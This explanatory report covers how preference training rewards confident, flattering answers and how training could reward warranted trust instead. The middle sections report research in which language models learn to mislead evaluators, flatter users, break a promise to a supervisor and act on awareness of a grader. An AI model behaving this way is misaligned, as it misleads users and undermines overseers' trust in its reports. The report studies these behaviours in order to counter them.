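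The inequality for badges shows how large a penalty needs to be. Take the paperwork badge that costs both makers $100,000 and brings each of them $300,000. A penalty for false claims deters the unsafe maker only if the expected penalty exceeds its $200,000 profit:

chance of being caught × penalty > $200,000

If regulators catch one false claim in 20, the penalty has to exceed $4 million to deter companies. An order without a fine deters a company only through legal costs, bad publicity and the threat of punishment for a repeat offense. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for carelessly approving bad sites, which would give them a reason to reject applicants.

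### What makes a safety claim informative

The public can learn more from a safety claim when the company doesn't control the test. If the company chooses the questions, it can pick ones its model answers well, and if it sees them in advance, it can train the model on them. But outside testers may need access to a model that the company wants to keep secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an attempt by Google DeepMind to make benchmark results for such models more credible by running the tests in cryptographically secure environments. This could help prevent cheating, but someone still has to choose a test that matters to users.

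Publishing failures is also informative, because a company with many serious failures has a stronger reason to hide them than a company with few. A published list is useful only if the company can't fill it with trivial faults, so outsiders need to be able to add to it. Edelman suggested that regulators collect and publish complaints about certified websites, as the US government does for airlines. Google DeepMind has invited outsiders to look for failures in AI models. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company launched the exam with a three-week public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail.

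A useful claim about a medical assistant might therefore be that an outside laboratory asked a named version 1,000 questions about drug interactions, four times each, that the assistant answered 930 of them correctly all four times, and that anyone can read the other 70. A pharmacist could check those 70 for the drugs she dispenses. If the figure were false, a regulator could prove it by repeating the test.

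## How training on human approval rewards sounding right

Much of an assistant's manner comes from preference training, which reinforces the kinds of answers people prefer. If the people judging the answers respond to tone as the participants in earlier experiments did, training strengthens whatever tone persuades them, such as confidence or flattery, even if the company never wanted an assistant that sounds better than it is.

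### How preference training works

After a language model has learned to generate text, developers train it on examples of good replies so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the answers receive scores, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

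People are too slow and expensive to score every answer. In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers instead ask people to compare a limited number of answers, usually two at a time. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will choose. Most reward models give each answer a score and turn the difference between two scores into a prediction:

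P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that 73% will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The training data contains only which answer each rater chose, so a vote for the correct answer is recorded the same way as a vote for the more polished one.

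Developers usually subtract a penalty when the assistant drifts too far from how it wrote before, because otherwise it may end up producing odd text that happens to score well. In theory, the best possible result of training with this penalty is:

new odds of A over B = old odds × (share who prefer A / share who prefer B)^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives agreeable and candid answers equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the agreeable answer. If β is 0.1, the odds of an agreeable answer after training are (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives one 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this result, but the formula shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the assistant.

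### Three rewards and the gaps between them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. True correctness (R*) is what developers want, and might be judged by several experts with no time limit. Human judgement (R^human) is the verdict of an ordinary evaluator who has a few minutes and may miss a subtle error. The trained proxy (R^train), which training optimises directly, is a cheap automatic imitation of human judgement, such as a reward model.

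An answer's style can earn reward whenever it influences human evaluators. In the invented example below, evaluators are more likely to approve an answer that sounds confident, and the reward model imitates their judgements perfectly.

| Version of the assistant | Answers that are right | Approval of right answers | Approval of wrong answers | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
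| Plain and never wrong | 100% | 80% | (none) | 80% |
| Assured | 60% | 90% | 70% | 82% |

The assured version is wrong 40% of the time, yet it gets more approval than a plain version that never makes a mistake. Training still rewards accuracy somewhat, because correcting one of the assured version's errors raises the chance of approval from 70% to 90%. But sounding assured is much easier to learn than medicine, so the assistant's tone is likely to change before its accuracy does.

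A reward model can also make mistakes that no person would. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising program whose summaries scored highly on an automatic measure but were barely readable. Developers can catch that kind of failure by looking at a few examples, but they are much less likely to catch an assistant that exploits the weaknesses of human judgement, because they share those weaknesses.

### How reward models score doubt

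Hedges offer a simple way to find out whether reward models treat style as a substitute for substance. A reward model may reasonably take something off for doubt about a right answer, but it should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a confident one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) expresses this as an ordering of scores, where r is the score:

r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

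All the reward models in the study significantly preferred wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that expressed doubt. Their accuracy at recognising correct answers also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. Training on such scores rewards an assistant for dropping hedges from wrong answers, where users most need them.

Older studies had found much the same bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models favoured higher confidence whether people had originally preferred or rejected the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If those scores follow the formula above, a plain statement would beat a hedged one in more than 99% of comparisons.

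The emphatic statements scored lower than the plain ones, so the reward model wasn't simply favoring emphatic wording. The human choices in the training data followed a similar pattern. Raters showed no preference for emphatic wording, but they chose hedged answers less often. This is understandable when they can't check either answer, since the hedged one seems to offer less. Fluent prose already sounds sure to readers, so raters can make an assistant overconfident just by preferring answers without hedges. Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance also encourage overconfidence, as the next section explains.

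### An experiment on learning to convince

A bias in a reward model matters to users only if it changes how the assistant behaves toward them. Wen and colleagues tested whether it does by having people judge answers from models before and after RLHF.

The researchers trained small models from the Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder families on two tasks, using three proxies for human judgement. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One reward model for this task imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and another imitated people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages. In the second task, the model wrote programs to solve difficult problems from a set called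 APPS, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

The programming proxy is similar to how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The proxy's correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts.

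The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of a model they were judging.

| Setup | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
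|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the setups. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so a change in which problems the models failed can't explain the increase. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on the questions with both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

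The trained models' arguments were more coherent. Before training, a model might start by defending answer A and end up defending B, which made the error easy to notice. Models invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence was more convincing after training, and in one case evaluators accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The trained models' faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's own, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

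As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed proxies caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### What the critics found

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard example of ordinary training teaching a model to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on it but found serious flaws in its setup, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence about how often normal training has that effect.

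The code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and estimated that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. Under these conditions, the model can't learn to answer correctly and the reward model can't check its answers, so training can only improve how good the argument sounds. In the critics' reruns, the trained models picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

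The critics then fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2, which couldn't handle such long texts, with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. With the full story available, training on the proxy mostly taught the model to answer correctly.

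In another test, they reintroduced the missing text problem but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. At one point the critique attributes that earlier fall entirely to the cuts and the uninformed reward model, but this result contradicts that. The older model or the original prompts must have contributed.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming setup had milder flaws. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. This could explain some of the 18-point rise in accepted faulty programs, but there is less reason to dismiss that rise than the results on questions.

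Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't read everything either. That is a fair reason to withhold the story from the reward model, but a poor one for hiding most of it from the model that has to answer. The team also mentioned neither restriction in the paper, which presented the training as standard.

The percentages in the table are therefore a bad guide to what happens in a well-run company. The comparison between the broken and repaired setups is more useful because it suggests when training on approval goes wrong. Being right is the easiest way for a model to win approval when it can find the right answer and the judge can recognise it, but when neither is possible, training can only reward persuasion. Raters comparing two summaries of a long contract are closer to the second situation than raters comparing two answers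 about a capital city.

### Why flattering answers get good ratings

When a question is personal, nobody may have a correct answer to check the reply against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a form of sycophancy that suits such questions, in which the assistant affirms users' actions or self-image. If a user writes, "I think I did something wrong", the assistant might reply that they did what was right for them, which flatters the user while contradicting what they said.

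The researchers tested 11 models on requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and statements about harmful or dishonest acts. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts. These rates exclude answers that took no clear side, which made up most of the typical model's answers to requests for advice.

In another widely quoted result, models judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum and sided with the writer 51% of the time, although readers had decided that every writer was in the wrong. Flipping a coin would produce about the same figure. The result shows that the models were bad at recognising these writers' faults, but a fair test of bias would also include posts where readers had sided with the writer.

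Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Depending on the experiment, supportive replies made people 25% to 62% more convinced they were in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

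People still rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the assistant again. In one experiment with imagined disputes and in the live chats, they reported 6% to 8% more trust in the assistant's ability and 6% to 9% more in its integrity. Participants often called the flattering assistant "objective" or "fair". A warmer, more human style did not clearly change how people judged the dispute, so the effect came from the agreement itself.

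The experiments had no neutral assistant, which makes the preference less surprising. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the critical chatbot in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results don't show whether people would also prefer flattery to a tactful reply that agreed with them on some points and challenged them on others. Nobody else had judged the conflicts in the live chats, so some of the people who became more confident may have been right.

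Companies can use signals such as users' quality ratings and choices to return in training, and even a small preference for sycophancy can matter. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such signals have probably already made models more sycophantic, though they didn't train a model to test this. Fortune (2026) quotes earlier Anthropic research that also attributed sycophancy partly to people's preference for it.

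According to the preprint, the 11 models were tested between March and August 2025. They included GPT-5 and Llama 4 Scout, so the problem persisted in models that were new at the time, but all 11 are now well behind the best assistants. The small models that Shi and colleagues tested in 2026, described in the section on warmth, sided with the user even more often, although on a different kind of test.

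### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which the company said had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night to reduce the damage, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

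OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

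An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the candid answer wins:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, against 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Training now favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal still scores the candid one higher by the same margin as before.

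Testing before the release missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. None of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

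The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new training signal had rewarded the model for being liked. In Wen and colleagues' terms, OpenAI used human judgement to check a model trained to score well on human judgement, which can't reveal a gap between that judgement and true quality.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let some users try updates early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the days after the release, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would put more weight on long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret bad advice, but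 someone who never learns the advice was bad may stay satisfied for years.

The company called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal. Still, this is evidence from a real product, which the laboratory studies lack. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish feedback from paid raters from feedback from users, and accept that user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. Paid raters can follow instructions to check facts, while users may press thumbs-up simply because they enjoyed the answer.

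### From pleasing people to satisfying the grader

Much recent training replaces human approval with automatic graders, which may, for example, run a program to see whether it works. This removes the reward for pleasing a human rater, but a model can still learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

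A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is then:

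gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (how often it uses the style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

If the figures are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The researchers also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with an imaginary European law in the same way. They put the claims in training documents because a capable model might not believe them if they appeared in a prompt, or might recognise the prompt as a test.

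Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. The increase was clear on simple Python tasks but uncertain on some other evaluations. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

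Another experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and was then given a task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
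| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken promises at nearly the same rate before reading any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. The 9% is more revealing because it shows that the model could keep its promise, and usually did once its training documents indicated that the grader would reward this. The same documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of whatever the grader wanted, but this influenced the model much less.

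A sycophantic assistant tells users what they seem to want to hear, whereas a reward-seeking one follows the grader's approval and may ignore what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. When the grader is a model of human approval, both kinds of assistant can give the same flattering answer. If the grading changes, a reward-seeking assistant could be candid in a test that penalises flattery and still flatter users elsewhere, while a sycophantic one will flatter anyone.

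The stages of o3 in this study were not the model that OpenAI released, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. Related signs have appeared in newer models, though. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its reward. This suggests that Fable 5's performance in training depended partly on awareness of the grader, although a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

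## How training could reward warranted trust

If models learn whatever their graders reward, developers can try rewarding correct user decisions instead of approval. An answer would earn credit if people accepted it when it was right or rejected it when it was wrong. In the previous section's invented example, an assured tone raised approval from 68% to 82% without making the assistant more accurate. A reward for correct decisions would give the plain version 68% and the assured one 66%, because the tone increased acceptance of wrong answers slightly more than acceptance of right ones. The plain version that was never wrong would rank first with 80%, whereas under approval it ranks below the assured one.

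To use such a reward, a developer has to know which answers are right and how people respond to them. The simplest methods ignore people's responses and only discourage the model from answering when it is likely to be wrong.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

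The errors begin earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out a particular person's birthday from a pattern. According to Kalai and colleagues' analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that such errors are still avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

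Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but the tests developers use to compare models mostly discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for that answer. The tenth gave some, but might still have scored it below a passable answer containing invented facts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but it also got slightly fewer questions right. A developer who chose between the two on accuracy would therefore pick o4-mini, even though it gives users many more wrong answers.

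### Charging for mistakes

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to make wrong answers cost something and to tell the model how much. The tester picks a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t, so the model does better by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and declining when it doesn't. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline.

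The threshold can be higher when a wrong answer would do more harm. If accepting a wrong answer about a drug dose does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as in the first section's example, a penalty of 5 gives a threshold of 5/6, so the assistant should answer only if it is more than 83% sure. For a recipe, a threshold of 50% might be enough.

OpenAI's published guidance on how its models should behave doesn't specify how confident a model should be before it answers. According to Kalai and colleagues, three of whom were current or former OpenAI employees, it only ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Right-or-wrong grading conflicts with this ranking because it gives no answer and a wrong answer the same score. But the ranking is consistent with any penalty above zero for wrong answers, so a model could follow it and guess when it is 10%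 sure, or decline to answer when it is 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each test question to include its scoring rule, a format they call an open rubric.

They tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against made-up answers. The model answers a question twice, compares its two answers, and declines if they conflict. The scores they report for SimpleQA imply roughly these results when the questions did not mention scoring:

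| Model | Right answers, before and after the safeguard | Wrong answers, before and after the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Judged by accuracy alone, the safeguard made every model worse. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, it made every model better, and GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated their scoring, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. (With no penalty, the models used the second answer to pick the better of the two instead of declining.)

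Telling the models the penalty also helped without the safeguard. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when it was told the penalty. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models still guessed far too often even when told the penalty, and they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may know more of the answers, but there will always be some questions that a model can't answer.

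*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B, when given no instruction about a confidence threshold, tended to decline to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. That is the right policy if a correct answer earns one point, declining earns none, and a wrong answer loses about 0.63 points, which is a smaller penalty than most users would want. When given explicit thresholds, the model declined more often as they rose, but its own confidence had too little influence. An extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 percentage points of threshold, which made the model somewhat too cautious.

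A stated penalty has a drawback as a training signal, because people who ask an assistant about a rash don't say how the answer will be marked. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a marking scheme are closer to everyday use. The reward-seeking models described in the previous section pose a further risk. Such a model can infer from a marking scheme that it is being graded, so it might learn to abstain properly only where it sees one and keep guessing elsewhere. Developers would therefore have to check that the model also abstains properly on ordinary questions.

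### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Declining to answer also withholds useful information. A guess at a plant's name that is 60% likely to be right is useful to someone who can look it up. The assistant could instead give its guess and state how likely it is to be right, but then training has to reward honest probabilities more than dishonest ones, or the model will state whichever probability earns the most reward.

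A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities that achieves this. The best-known example is the Brier score from the section on safety claims, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If the model's true chance of being right is p and it states q, its expected loss is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part of the right-hand side is the same whatever confidence the model reports. The second part is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating confidence increases the expected loss. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected loss is 0.24 when it reports 60%, 0.33 when it reports 90% and 0.40 when it reports 100%.

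The squaring is essential. If the loss were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, the same model's expected loss would be 0.48 if it stated 60% and only 0.40 if it stated 100%. Training on that score would teach it to sound certain about anything it assigned a probability above 50%.

### Adding calibration to the reward

The Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. A model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence, and have a perfect loss of zero, compared with 0.24 for an honest attempt at 60%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by combining the score with the usual point for a correct answer:

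reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states its true chance of being right, p, earns an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a stated and true 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average, and a deliberate error earns nothing. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

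Some other proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, would fail here. The logarithmic score penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score in this reward, an honest answer at 60% confidence would average 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, and a deliberate error at 0% confidence would score higher, at 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their approach works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded, provided the reward for correctness is large enough.

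The researchers call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, and tried it on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one passage. A third of the examples included both passages the model needed, a third were missing one, and a third were missing both, so the model often had good reason for doubt. For each question, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy with a reward for correctness alone. The table uses the two measures from the section on confident tone: calibration error, and discrimination, where 0.5 is chance.

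| Questions | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six unfamiliar sets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | Correctness and calibration | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On questions like those in training, the calibration error almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The confidence levels of the model trained on correctness alone did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the calibration reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

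Most of the gain came from the reward, and prompting did little by itself. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still just 0.09 when it was prompted to skip the analysis, which also made its answers less than half as long. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis and then trained it on mathematics, calibration improved further, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%, below the 47.8% it had before any training.

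*RL-ARC* (2026) extends this idea. Its reward also subtracts a Brier score from the point for correctness, but the method uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning as well as at the end.

Damani and colleagues did not show the confidence levels to users. Their format of one answer with one confidence level also suits a quiz better than a conversation. A reply about a diagnosis might contain 15 claims, and a reader couldn't tell from a figure of 70% at the end which ones were reliable.

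### Scoring what a reader concludes

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, deal with long answers by scoring the predictions that someone makes after reading them. Training works like this:

1. A language model turns a quiz question with a known answer into an open request, such as a request for a paragraph about what kind of creature a tanager is.
2. The assistant writes the paragraph.
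3. A reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question.
4. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

Under the logarithmic score, the reward is −0.11 if the reader is 90% sure that a tanager is a bird, −0.69 at 50%, and −2.30 at 10%. The score is safe here because the assistant can't choose what the right answer is, so a deliberate error would only lead the reader away from the right answer.

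The assistant also needs to be able to express doubt before training can refine how it does so. The researchers sampled many paragraphs on the same subject from Llama 2 7B and had a stronger model merge them into one, stating how confident to be in each claim based on how many of the paragraphs made it. They fine-tuned Llama on the merged versions. People would have been too slow to act as readers during training, so the researchers used two small models instead, one to list the possible answers in a paragraph and the other to assign the probabilities.

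Human readers made better-calibrated predictions from the resulting paragraphs than from those of a comparison model trained for factual accuracy, and their predictions were at least about as accurate. The advantage also held for science and biomedical questions in tests with simulated readers. The method improved both calibration and accuracy on short biographies, a task not included in training, though Band and colleagues attributed part of the accuracy to vaguer claims, which are harder to get wrong.

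Their sample answers show what users would gain and lose. Asked what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns, the comparison model confidently credited him with the Maxim machine gun. The calibrated model put 50% on the Maxim gun, 25% on another machine gun and 25% on the silencer, the correct answer. Its reader would probably still pick the wrong invention but would know to look it up. Asked for the name of elements that share properties of metals and nonmetals, the comparison model correctly answered "metalloids", while the calibrated model gave that answer only 70%. The calibrated model also expressed doubt about details nobody had asked about, including a 50% chance that plants lie dormant for several years. Someone who read such answers every day might well start to skip the percentages.

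### Training on a listener's reactions

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) comes closest to the target at the start of this section, because it trains a model directly on whether a listener accepts its answers. One copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Another copy, the listener, estimated how likely it was to accept each one. The researchers told the listener to ignore what it knew about the subject, but it had trouble doing so, so they blanked out the answer itself and had the listener judge only the manner of the reply.

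They then ranked the four possible outcomes:

right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

This ranking produced about 14,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reply in each pair more likely without a separate reward model.

In the human test, five people recruited online played a trivia game in which the model's answers appeared as a teammate's suggestions. The researchers left out questions whose answers the players already knew.

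| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

Players accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones, which is how an informative cue should work. With the same five-to-one weighting of harm, the total falls from 166 units to 92. But five people is a very small sample, and different people judged the two models, so some of the difference may reflect who was playing. Some may also come from the trained model declining to answer more often. In an automatic test, it declined about 25% of questions, compared with under 1% before training.

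The trained model hedged more when it was wrong, and gave more detail in a more authoritative tone when it was right. Its confident wording had therefore begun to indicate that an answer was correct, whereas in most assistants such wording only reassures. The model could also be rude. When asked what month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it claimed 100% confidence and added "Duh". A more serious weakness is that the training checked only whether the final answer was correct, so it could reward invented details that made a correct answer more convincing. The models were already prone to making up experiences, such as having seen a film at the cinema.

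The benefit extended beyond trivia to TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, where the truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, though the informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. With the simulated listener, the method also improved discrimination in a version of Llama 3 ten times as large. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, but the problem the method addresses persists. The reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* in 2026 still preferred blunt errors to hedged ones.

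### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Readers need a confidence level less when they can check the answer themselves. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) train models to write solutions that are easy to check, a property they call legibility. A small verifier model learns to predict whether a solution is correct. Training rewards a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepts. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

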